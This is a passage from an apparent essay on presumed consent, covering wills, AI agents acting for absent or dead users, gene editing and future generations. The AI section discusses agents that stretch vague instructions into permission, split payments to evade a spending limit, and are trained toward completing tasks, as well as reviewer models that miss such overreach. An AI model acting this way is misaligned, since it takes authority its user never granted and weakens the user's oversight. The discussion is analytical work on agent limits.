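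English law limits when a judge can consider such a prediction. Courts can look at outside evidence of what a person intended only if the will is meaningless or ambiguous, and the Law Commission's draft bill would keep this rule. A judge therefore has to recognise the ambiguity first. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's answer can push aside the rival readings a dispute depends on. If a model interprets "my grandchildren" as plainly meaning the three the family knew about, the executor may pay them and never ask a judge about the fourth.

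## AI agents whose user has died or cannot be reached

Burkhard Schafer imagined software that a person trains to speak for him after his death. An AI agent may also act for a dead person without anyone having planned it, because it keeps working until someone switches it off. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents buy things for a user (Bonk, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). The user must still approve each purchase, but Wagman predicts in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that this safeguard will not last, because an agent that needs approval every time is only "a faster checkout button".

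Suppose that Ruth, a retired teacher who lives alone in Ohio, has an agent with more freedom than that. It pays her bills, answers routine messages and manages $200,000 of savings. She has told it to keep things running and to ask her before spending more than $1,200 at once. One Monday in March she stops answering. By Thursday three decisions are waiting:

- Her home insurance lapses on Friday, and the renewal price has risen to $1,400.
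- Her nephew Daniel wants the $5,000 she said she would "probably" give him for a car.
- Share prices are falling, and in January she mentioned that she might move her savings into bonds if the market looked shaky.

Ruth may be dead, unconscious in a hospital, or walking in the mountains without a phone signal. The agent can't tell which, and what it may do depends partly on the answer.

### Authority after death or incapacity

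If a human assistant managed Ruth's affairs, lawyers would call her the principal and the assistant her agent. In England and the United States, an agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies. English courts have also been strict when a principal loses capacity. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become mentally incapable. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs because they had claimed an authority they no longer had.

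American law now gives more protection to agents who don't know that their principal has died. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, the principal's death ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that most states have adopted, similarly protects an agent who acts in good faith without knowing of the death. The Uniform Commercial Code goes further for banks. Even a bank that knows its customer is dead may pay her checks for ten days after her death, as long as she wrote them before she died and nobody with a claim to the account tells the bank to stop.

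Ordinary authority also ends if the principal permanently loses the capacity to make decisions. Many people therefore sign a durable power of attorney, which lets somebody they trust pay their bills while they are in a coma. That power ends at death. The executor then takes charge, but a court may take weeks to appoint one.

| What has happened to Ruth | A human agent with ordinary authority | A human agent with a durable power of attorney |
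|---|---|---|
| She is out of reach | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| She has permanently lost capacity | Loses it on notice | Keeps it |
| She has died | Loses it on notice | Loses it on learning of the death |

Germany's Civil Code instead presumes, in case of doubt, that an agent's mandate continues after the principal's death, although the heirs can revoke it. In France the mandate ends, but the agent must finish business already begun if delay would be dangerous. The common-law rule gives the heirs control sooner, while the German rule avoids a period when nobody can pay the bills.

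It is hard to say when software has notice of an event. Suppose a hospital emails at nine o'clock to say that Ruth has died, and her AI agent makes a payment five minutes later. A human assistant might not have opened the email yet. Software that processes every message on arrival has arguably had notice for five minutes, even if it misclassified the email as an appointment. The email may also be a fraud, sent by someone who wants her accounts frozen or an inheritance released.

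Ordinary automatic payments can continue for years after a person dies without anyone noticing the death. In 2014 a contractor found the body of Pia Farrenkopf in the garage of her house in Pontiac, Michigan. She had probably been dead for about five years. Automatic payments from her bank account had covered her bills until the money ran out, and the contractor came only because the bank had foreclosed on the house.

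Ruth's agent could do better than a standing payment because it can detect that she has stopped replying. But it could do worse if it replies for her, since a friend who asks how she is and gets the answer "All well, thanks!" won't go round and knock. The most urgent thing it can do on Thursday is to stop answering as Ruth and ask her sister Anne or a neighbour to check on her. That presumes her consent to a small loss of privacy, and the justification is the same as for treating an unconscious patient in an emergency. If she is lying on the kitchen floor, she would almost certainly want someone to come.

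### Protecting an absent person's property

Now suppose the neighbour sees water running out under Ruth's front door. The neighbour calls a plumber and pays him $300, although Ruth has never given her any authority. Countries whose private law descends from Roman law have a doctrine for this called *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without authority. The jurist Ulpian explained that it served absent people, who might otherwise lose their property because nobody defended it.

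Under the German Civil Code, the neighbour must act as Ruth's interests require, taking into account what Ruth actually wants or can be presumed to want. She must tell Ruth as soon as she can, and wait for a decision unless waiting would be dangerous. If the repair was in Ruth's interest and matched her wishes, Ruth owes her the $300. If the neighbour should have realized that Ruth would object, she must pay for any resulting damage, however careful she was. But if she is averting an immediate danger, she is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

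Roman jurists argued about a man who props up somebody else's building. He could recover his costs even if the building later burned down, because they judged the usefulness of his act by the circumstances at the time. But Celsus pointed out that the owner might have abandoned the building because he couldn't afford to repair it. Propping it up would then go against the owner's decision, even though most owners would find it useful. A court that asks only what a sensible owner would want has replaced the question of what the absent owner wanted, much as adding "if he were rational" can change the question about hypothetical consent.

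English judges have generally refused to award payment to people who help without being asked. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), a man who had paid a premium to keep a life insurance policy from lapsing tried to recover the money from the proceeds and lost. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". American law is closer to the German rule. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) allows repayment to someone who protects another person's property, but only if it was reasonable to assume that the owner would want this.

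If a human stranger faced the three decisions about Ruth's affairs, renewing her house insurance would fit the doctrine well. The cover is useful, she has renewed it every year, and the renewal can't wait past Friday. Daniel's car is less urgent, and even a human agent with a general power of attorney would have trouble with it, since the Uniform Power of Attorney Act doesn't let agents make gifts unless the document expressly says so.

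Deciding whether to sell Ruth's shares in a falling market is harder than deciding whether to fix a burst pipe. Every day of waiting may cost money in both cases, but the benefit of stopping a leak is already clear when the plumber does it. Selling after a fall might save Ruth $20,000 or lock in a loss just before prices recover, so the falling price is a reason to hurry only for someone who already knows that selling is right.

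### Whether these rules cover software

The law of agency and *negotiorum gestio* both apply to people and companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* says in a comment that a computer program can't be an agent, and treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, uses the phrase "electronic agent" and allows such a program to form a contract even if no human looked at the terms, but it doesn't give the program duties or authority of its own. No statute or reported decision appears to apply the rules about a principal's death, or *negotiorum gestio*, to an AI agent.

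Legally, then, Ruth's agent is more like her automatic payments than like a trusted assistant. The comparison is poor because her standing payment to the gas company only repeats a decision she made, while the agent could make new decisions about her savings after she is dead. If it sells her shares at the bottom of the market, her heirs will want to know who should bear the loss.

Wagman describes a similar gap for living users. She imagines an agent that stays within a $5,000 vacation budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment was authorized and every seller delivered. The loss could fall on the user whose instruction was vague, the company whose model misread it, the seller, the platform that ranked the options, or the firm that processed the payment, and there is no rule for choosing among them. She suggests, among other options, putting the loss on whoever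 could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something like this when they made businesses without chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud.

For a user who has died, that test points to the company that supplies the agent. Ruth can't supervise anything, and her heirs may not know the agent exists. The company can see that she hasn't logged in for two weeks while money keeps leaving her account. But a company that knows it will pay for every wrong guess may program its agents to stop at the first unanswered question, in which case Ruth's insurance would lapse.

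Ruth could make a more conventional arrangement today by giving Anne a durable power of attorney and letting her use the agent. The software would then be Anne's tool, and a person would hold the authority, receive the bad news and answer for mistakes. This only works for people who have someone like Anne to appoint.

### What developers tell their models to do

Since there is so little law on AI agents, much depends on the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's main one is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

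Under the new rules, a model should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and should not turn a request made in one situation into a standing preference. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). By these rules, Ruth's remark in January is evidence about her attitude to risk but isn't an order to sell.

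The Spec also touches on the philosophical dispute over hypothetical consent. As Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model may point out that a user will probably regret an angry email, but may not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" she has already made. Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that a hypothetical contract is not an actual contract. Mowshowitz adds that the Spec prohibits models from delegating acts they are forbidden to do themselves, and requires them to treat side effects as real even when the situation looks like a test.

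An earlier version, by OpenAI (2025), gave a more everyday example of a mistaken inference, in which a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. It instructed the model to identify which of its actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask where appropriate. This is good advice, but asking only helps if the user can answer.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) gives Claude somewhat more room to interpret. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what people want, "neither too literally nor too liberally", and infer unstated standards. But it should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. For longer autonomous tasks, the document suggests finding ways to ask a human while continuing other work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse.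 Claude should take particular care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

The constitution also says that being unhelpful is never automatically "safe", and that Anthropic takes the risk of too much caution as seriously as the risk of harm. It tells Claude to treat instructions in emails and documents as information rather than commands. If Daniel writes that his aunt has died and he needs the $5,000 for the funeral, the agent has a reason to find out whether she is alive, but the message doesn't give him authority over her money.

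Microsoft's draft code is the most restrictive. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Under that rule, Ruth's agent could not split the $1,400 premium into two $700 payments to stay under her limit.

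These documents state the companies' aims. KIberblick points out that OpenAI says the models people use do not yet fully follow the Spec. All three companies also rely heavily on the agent asking its user, and Ruth's agent has been asking since Monday without an answer.

### How well models predict one person

If nobody answers, the agent could try to predict what Ruth would say. Its evidence may be unusually good, since it has years of her messages, payments and decisions. Researchers have tested how well language models imitate particular living people, who can say whether the imitation was right.

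The best-known test is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. The participants also answered the survey themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

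The simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers. People often quote this as though the simulations were right 85 per cent of the time, but they were right about 69 per cent of the time. The participants gave the same answer after two weeks about 81 per cent of the time, and the published figure comes from dividing one by the other:

0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

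Allowing for people's inconsistency is fair, because no model can reliably predict an answer that changes from one fortnight to the next. But an agent that acted on the prediction would still go against what the person said in almost a third of cases. The interviews did help, since simulations given only basic demographic facts scored 71 per cent on the same adjusted scale. For games in which participants divided real money, the researchers instead measured the correlation between simulated and actual choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. After a similar adjustment, the correlation was 0.66, so a simulation could easily be wrong about what Ruth would do with her savings.

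*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a larger series of tests, was less favourable. It compared Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions with models of them, or "digital twins", in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, which was no better than simulations based on demographics alone. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.2.

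Both numbers can be true because, as with the predictions about CPR, a model can often be right by giving the most popular answer. The personal data improved the correlation in Peng and Gui's studies, so the twins captured something about individuals. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. An agent that relied on such predictions would make more mistakes for people outside those groups.

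Models can learn more from people's choices than from their opinions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. In nearly all of those experiments, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialized theories psychologists had built. The tasks were mostly small and repetitive, such as picking between two gambles, so the results are more relevant to routine decisions like paying bills than to whether to sell everything in a falling market, which a user may have to decide only twice in her life.

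Most of these studies used models that are now old, and newer models may do better. None of the studies tested whether a model could predict what a person would permit.

### Why a predicted answer is not permission

Suppose Ruth answered 300 requests from her agent last year and approved 293 of them, or 98 per cent. She approved 289 of the 290 requests about bills, but only four of the ten proposals to change her investments. The 98 per cent figure would seriously mislead the agent if it now had to decide whether to change her investments.

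Better statistics would fix that mistake, but two problems would remain. One is that Ruth approved those payments after seeing them. She may have said yes readily because she knew she would have a chance to say no. If the agent treats those approvals as a reason to stop asking, it removes the condition under which she gave them. She is like Japa Pallikkathayil's colleague, who would gladly lend a book but resents anyone who takes it without asking.

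The other problem is that asking someone a question can lead them to think it through and change their mind. If the agent had been able to ask Ruth about selling her shares, she might have looked at the tax bill, called Anne, and decided to sell a quarter of them. A prediction of how she would react to "Shall I sell?" leaves out those steps. The Model Spec's distinction between helping a user to reflect and predicting the result of that reflection makes sense for the same reason.

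The agent could instead predict whether Ruth would accept its acting without asking. This is the right question, and it is sometimes easy to answer. Someone who goes hiking for a week would not want to come home to a house without electricity because an agent needed approval to pay the bill. But there is little evidence for answering it in harder cases, because people seldom say which decisions they would be content to have made without being asked, and the surveys used to build digital twins don't include questions about this.

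Ruth did say something about it when she set the $1,200 limit. In David Enoch's terms, she exercised sovereignty by deciding that she should have the last word on large payments. She probably set the limit with restaurants and airline tickets in mind and would be dismayed to lose her insurance over it. Even so, the agent can't treat the limit as a mistaken prediction.

The agent may not have to, since it can ask the insurer for a grace period or, if the policy allows it, pay $120 for one month's cover. A month's cover would leave the decision for Ruth, or whoever takes over, to make in April. This differs from splitting the bill into two payments of $700, which Microsoft's draft would forbid, because those payments would spend the whole amount without the check Ruth wanted.

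### When the agent needs the answer to be yes

A human agent who wants to finish a job has a motive to believe that the principal would approve. Bereaved parents who ask for their son's sperm have a similar conflict, because they report his wishes and also want the grandchild. People in this position can be biased without lying. In an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995), pairs of students read the evidence about an injured motorcyclist's claim and tried to agree on a settlement. Of the pairs who learned which side they represented before reading the evidence, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned afterwards. Knowing their side in advance had apparently changed how they read the evidence.

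AI agents can have a similar bias even without anything like human wishes. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks. If the grader checks only that the bill was paid, an agent that infers permission and pays it scores well, while one that stops to ask may score nothing. Training then favours whatever reasoning led to the payment, including generous readings of what the user had allowed. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission for something nobody had approved.

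Ruth's instruction to "keep things running" could be stretched in the same way. It plainly covers the water bill and, on a looser reading, the insurance. An agent that has already drafted the sale of her shares could then justify the sale by reading the instruction to include protecting her savings.

Even an unbiased agent will find permission too often if it keeps looking. Suppose it considers eight separate pieces of evidence, such as old emails and past purchases, and each has a 10 per cent chance of seeming to authorize an act that Ruth would refuse. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them will seem to is:

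1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

An agent that stops searching at the first apparent sign of permission will therefore authorize itself more than half the time. To avoid this, it would have to count the evidence against permission too, and decide before searching how much evidence it needs.

Commercial interests can push in the same direction. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no share of Wallet transactions at launch, but warns that platforms may later earn money from sellers, and proposes a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers owe their clients. If the company behind Ruth's agent earned a fee on each trade, it would make money whenever the agent presumed her consent to one, and Ruth wouldn't be there to question how often it traded.

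One remedy is to let something other than the agent decide whether it has permission. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's programming agent. A second model reviews the agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. This reviewer sees the user's requests and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which agents exceeded what users had authorized. Those users were also around to discover the damage, whereas a reviewer for Ruth's agent might be the only check for weeks, and it could judge what she wanted no better than the agent could.

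### What it costs to keep asking

An agent that always stops avoids these mistakes but makes others. If Ruth's agent stops, her insurance lapses on Friday, and a week later the phone company cuts off the number the hospital is using to try to reach her family. If she comes back from the mountains, she will have good reason to doubt that the agent was useful.

Asking for permission too often also makes it a weaker safeguard. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests, and that people who have to click "approve" so often stop paying attention. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent, though experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have stopped checking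 each step and started watching for problems instead. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it requires someone to be available to monitor it.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, gave language models programming tasks with important details removed. Models that could ask for the missing details performed up to 74 per cent better than models that could not. But the models were poor at recognizing which tasks had details missing, and therefore at knowing when to ask.

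These are measurements of programmers at work, who can answer within minutes. For someone who has disappeared, the formula in the first section needs a third option, which is to wait. Let m be the expected cost of the better of the two immediate choices, so it is the smaller of (1 − p)A for acting and pR for holding back. Let r be the chance that somebody with authority answers in time, and W the cost of the delay. If an answer prevents any mistake, waiting has an expected cost of W + (1 − r)m. That is less than m when:

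W < r × m

Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that Ruth would want the month's insurance. Buying it against her wishes would waste $120, so the expected cost of acting is $1.20. With an even chance of hearing from her within a week, waiting is worthwhile only if a week without insurance costs less than 60 cents, so the agent should pay.

For the shares, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that she would want to sell, and that a mistake either way costs $20,000. Selling now has an expected cost of $8,000, and doing nothing $12,000. If waiting again has an even chance of getting an answer, it is better than selling now as long as the delay costs less than $4,000. The figures are invented, but the gap between 60 cents and $4,000 is large enough that many other assumptions would lead to the same two decisions.

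If there is no chance of a reply, r is zero and waiting achieves nothing. The comparison then favours selling, with a loss of $8,000 against $12,000 for keeping the shares, before counting the separate wrong of acting without asking. If that wrong counts for as much as a $5,000 loss, the total for selling rises to $13,000 and the agent should leave the shares alone. Reasonable people will disagree about the $5,000, and in any case a 60 per cent prediction is a weak basis for trading somebody's life savings.

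Ruth's death doesn't necessarily reduce r to zero, because authority may pass to someone else. Once a court appoints her executor, the agent should send its questions to the executor instead of to Ruth's phone.

### Instructions for silence

Ruth could have settled much of this in advance by telling the agent that if she doesn't reply for five days, it should call Anne, stop answering messages in her name, keep paying for utilities and insurance up to $2,000, and make no gifts or trades. This would be express consent to each of those acts, and the agent would have far less to predict. If Ruth were only hiking, the false alarm would do little harm beyond leading Anne to make an unnecessary phone call.

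Wagman wants all agents to have mandates of roughly this kind. They would record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Google's Agent Payments Protocol already uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user requested and approved. As Wagman says, a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user. It also can't prove that the user is still alive when the agent relies on it.

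Such instructions also can't do everything a will does. If Ruth had written that Daniel should get his $5,000 after a month's silence, and she had died on the Monday, the agent's authority would have ended by the time it learned of her death. Her note would be unlikely to meet the ordinary rules for wills, because it was written in an app without witnesses, so Daniel would have to ask the executor. The instructions also don't replace the separate settings that control who may open her accounts after her death.

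Emergency instructions may also be out of date. Ruth could have chosen Anne in 2026 and quarrelled with her in 2028, and people rarely revise these instructions, just as they rarely revise their wills. An agent could ask Ruth once a year to confirm hers, while she is well and has time to think.

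## Deciding for people who do not yet exist

Ruth's agent can guess what she wants by reading years of her messages or asking her sister. It can't do this for a woman who will live in 2150, because she has no letters, habits or religion, and no relative remembers her. A prediction about a dead or unconscious person can at least be right or wrong about wishes that person once had. This woman has no wishes yet, and the decisions people make now will help form them. If a city builds motorways instead of railways, people will grow up there liking driving, and they may approve of the motorways for that reason.

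People alive today know a good deal about what will be good for someone who does not yet exist. That person will need clean water and will be better off without cancer. This knowledge supports something like an English court's judgment of a patient's best interests, but not substituted judgment.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a deeper difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Large policies affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations they also affect who exists.

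Parfit compared a policy of conserving natural resources with one of depleting them. Suppose depletion makes life slightly better for people alive now. Two centuries later, a different 1,000 people live in a valley under each policy. Their lives rate 80 on a well-being scale under conservation and 50 under depletion, which is still well worth living. Depletion isn't worse for the thousand who live at 50, because they would never have existed under conservation. It isn't worse for the thousand who would have lived at 80 either, because they never exist. Most people still think depletion is wrong, although it is hard to name anyone it makes worse off.

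A woman born under depletion would never have lived if the government had chosen conservation, so if she is glad to be alive, she has a reason to agree to depletion. A man born under conservation has the same reason to agree to conservation. The chance of agreement, p in the first section's formula, may therefore be close to 1 for both policies, in which case presumed consent can't help anyone choose between them.

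Her answer is also ambiguous. A woman who says she is happy to be alive has not said that her ancestors were entitled to use up the oil and topsoil, just as someone whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad to exist without approving of the war.

One could instead imagine a person who doesn't know which policy will create her. If she is certain to exist under either, she will choose conservation and a life at 80. If she might never exist, she may prefer whichever policy creates the most people, even at a lower standard of living. Her answer depends on how the question describes her, and she has no character of her own that could settle it. Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies fully here, because her imagined consent adds nothing to the argument about what is fair.

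Presumed consent makes more sense for some choices about future people than for others. In *Wrongful Life*, McMahan (2001) compares two negligent doctors. One wrongly assures a couple before conception that they run no risk of passing on a genetic defect, and they have a child with a cognitive impairment. The other doctor's negligence during a pregnancy leaves a treatable fetus untreated, and the child is born with an impairment that treatment could have prevented. "She would have agreed to the treatment" makes sense in the second case because the treatment would have helped that same child. It makes little sense in the first because, with the right advice, the couple would have had a different child.

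Parfit's own answer drops consent. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. Depletion is wrong by this principle, even though it has no victim. The principle doesn't cover choices that change how many people there will be, and Parfit never found a theory that satisfied him for those cases.

### Shiffrin's argument about harm and benefit

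Parfit's example leaves open whether people can presume a child's consent to being created. The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that they can't, at least not in the way a doctor presumes an unconscious patient's consent. Her paper concerns lawsuits over "wrongful life". A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, illustrates these lawsuits with a boy named Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful condition.

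Shiffrin begins with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from something worse. The rescuer does nothing wrong. She then imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but has no way to speak to them. He drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone, but one breaks an islander's arm. The islander admits he is better off overall, and he might have agreed if the rich man had been able to ask. Shiffrin still thinks the rich man has wronged him and owes him something for the injury.

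The islander may gain more overall than the rescued man does, so the size of the gain can't explain the difference. Shiffrin's explanation is that the rescuer prevents a greater harm, while the rich man confers what she calls a pure benefit. Hypothetical consent can justify harming someone to spare them a worse harm, but not harming them to improve a life that was already going tolerably well.

Having a child looks more like dropping the gold, because every life includes pain and ends in death, and a child who is never conceived suffers nothing from missing out on life. Shiffrin adds that the harms of life can be severe and that nobody can escape them without great hardship. She also notes that parents who presume a child's consent can't base the presumption on anything about that child. She concludes that creating a person is morally riskier than most parents suppose and may leave them owing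 more to the child, but not that people should stop having children.

A natural reply is that the islander had a body and a life of his own before the gold fell, and the rich man intruded on them without permission, violating what David Enoch calls sovereignty. A child has no earlier life for conception to intrude on. Shiffrin can answer that the harm comes later, once the child exists, as in Chris Heathwood's toxic waste example.

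Ordinary parenting is a harder case for Shiffrin. Most people think parents may make a reluctant daughter practise the violin through years of boredom and sore fingers, even if she would have had a good life without music. If they are right, some harms are small enough to impose for the sake of a benefit. Shiffrin's distinction is more convincing when the harm is grave and the person could easily have done without the benefit.

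### Consent and heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him.

In *Experts debate*, Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, objects that people who take part in medical research should give fully informed consent, but a heritable genome edit could affect many generations who can't. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, replied in an editorial quoted by BioEdge that people already pass on education, homes and a world without certain diseases, "generally without consulting future grandchildren". *Initial heritable genome editing* (Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason, 2022) reports that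 the Canadian philosopher Françoise Baylis calls the consent objection a red herring because embryos don't consent to anything.

These replies show that a lack of consent can't be enough to make an edit wrong, since nobody consents to unedited genes either. They don't show that an edit is harmless. A child can get a disease by chance without being wronged, but a doctor who causes the same disease by careless editing is accountable for it.

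Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu (2016), in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*, argue that the right question is whether the people who bear the risks can also expect benefits that outweigh them. They use the case of Jesse Gelsinger to show that insisting on consent can increase harm. Gelsinger was managing a mild form of a metabolic disorder by diet when he joined a gene therapy trial at 18. Ethicists had advised the researchers to recruit adults like him because adults could consent. He died of an immune reaction. Gyngell and colleagues think the researchers should have tried the therapy in infants with the severe form, who could not consent but would otherwise have died within a year.

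Parents can consent for a child, and for a fetus that needs surgery. The law lets a mother consent to fetal surgery because the surgery is likely to help, and it doesn't require her to predict what the child would say. The bioethicist Jan Smolenski objects that a parent who consents to gene editing can only speculate about the child's wishes, but a mother who agrees to fetal surgery knows no more about her child's wishes than she would about an embryo's.

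Whether editing an embryo helps the child can depend on what the parents would have done without it. About 19 per cent of women having IVF produce only one viable embryo, according to Gyngell and colleagues. Suppose a couple's only embryo would develop cystic fibrosis. If they would have implanted it anyway, editing spares the child a serious disease, and presuming the child's agreement is much like presuming an unconscious patient's. If they would have discarded it, the child exists only because the clinic offered editing. Any side effects then come with existing at all, and the doctor is closer to Shiffrin's rich man. Under Shiffrin's distinction, an edit to raise a child's intelligence would also be hard to justify by presumed consent, since a child of ordinary intelligence has suffered no harm.

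Later descendants may not share the interests of the child whose genes are edited. Gyngell and colleagues describe a gene variant that protects against malaria but may increase susceptibility to HIV. Parents in a region with a lot of malaria and little HIV might reasonably presume their child would want the variant. If HIV later spread through the region, their great-grandchildren might wish nobody had made the edit.

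In November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways to reverse germline edits undermine the case for a ban, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). Reversibility would make a wrong presumption of consent less harmful, because a descendant who objected to an edit could have it undone or avoid passing it on. But reversal would come too late for someone whose edit had already made her ill.

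Lawmakers have mostly avoided guessing what descendants would want and have simply banned the practice:

| Place | Rule on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|
| Countries bound by the Oviedo Convention, 29 as of 2022 | The treaty forbids it |
| United States | Since 2015, a condition in federal spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials |
| United Kingdom | Researchers may edit embryos under licence but must destroy them within 14 days |
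| Japan | A law passed in July 2026 provides for up to ten years in prison |

*Drawing a line* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) covers the treaty, *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) quotes the American condition, and *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (ISCT, 2025) describes the British rules. Japan's law still allows basic research if scientists submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days, according to *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

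*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. According to Dalhousie University (2020), 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. That was still true in November 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected.

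Safety is a stronger reason for these bans than consent. A clinic can test a few cells of an edited embryo, but testing every cell would destroy it, so nobody can confirm that the edit reached them all. A report in June 2026 found that a more precise technique, base editing, fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others, according to a newsletter from the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), which campaigns against heritable editing.

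### The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner

A ban can protect future people from one technology, but ordinary decisions about roads, schools and energy affect them too. Several countries have appointed officials to speak for them. The Welsh post has lasted longer than those in Israel, whose parliament had a commission for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary, which created an ombudsman for them in 2008 and reduced the office to a deputy's post a few years later.

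*The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh Parliament (Minnis, 2026), explains that the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 gives public bodies well-being goals and duties. They must meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises and monitors these bodies, and can review how well a body protects long-term interests. The body must then take reasonable steps to follow any recommendation from the review or give a good reason for not doing so. The Commissioner can't fine anyone or block a decision. The Auditor General for Wales separately examines whether public bodies comply with the Act.

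The best-known test was a plan to build a motorway around Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to know how much difference Howe made. The present Commissioner points to a smaller result in *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), which reports that all 13 local boards that coordinate public services are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before the office's last major report.

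A Senedd committee was less impressed when it reviewed the Act's first ten years. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee found that implementation had been too slow, few people knew about the Act, and public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking. It also concluded that the Act lacks the power to hold those bodies to account, and wants the government to reform it before the 2030 election. Mick Antoniw, a former minister, told the committee that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The Commissioner warmly welcomed the committee's report.

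Even with more power, the Commissioner would not know what future people want. This hardly matters for flood defences, because nobody wants a flooded house. It matters more for a nuclear power station, which would give people in 2100 clean electricity but leave them radioactive waste. Two conscientious commissioners could give opposite advice about it, and neither could offer any evidence of what those people would choose. The office protects future people's interests, as a guardian protects a young child's, and the Act sensibly doesn't require it to report anyone's consent.

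### Playing an imaginary future generation

Economists in Japan have tested whether giving future people a representative changes what a group decides. In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016), participants played a game in groups of three, with each group standing for one generation. A group could take a larger sum of money, which reduced what later groups could get, or a smaller sum, which didn't. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) explains the research with a version in which the first group chooses between $36 and $27. If it takes the $36, the next group has to choose between $27 and $18. If it takes the $27, the next group also chooses between $36 and $27. The members of each group discuss the decision and then divide the money among themselves.

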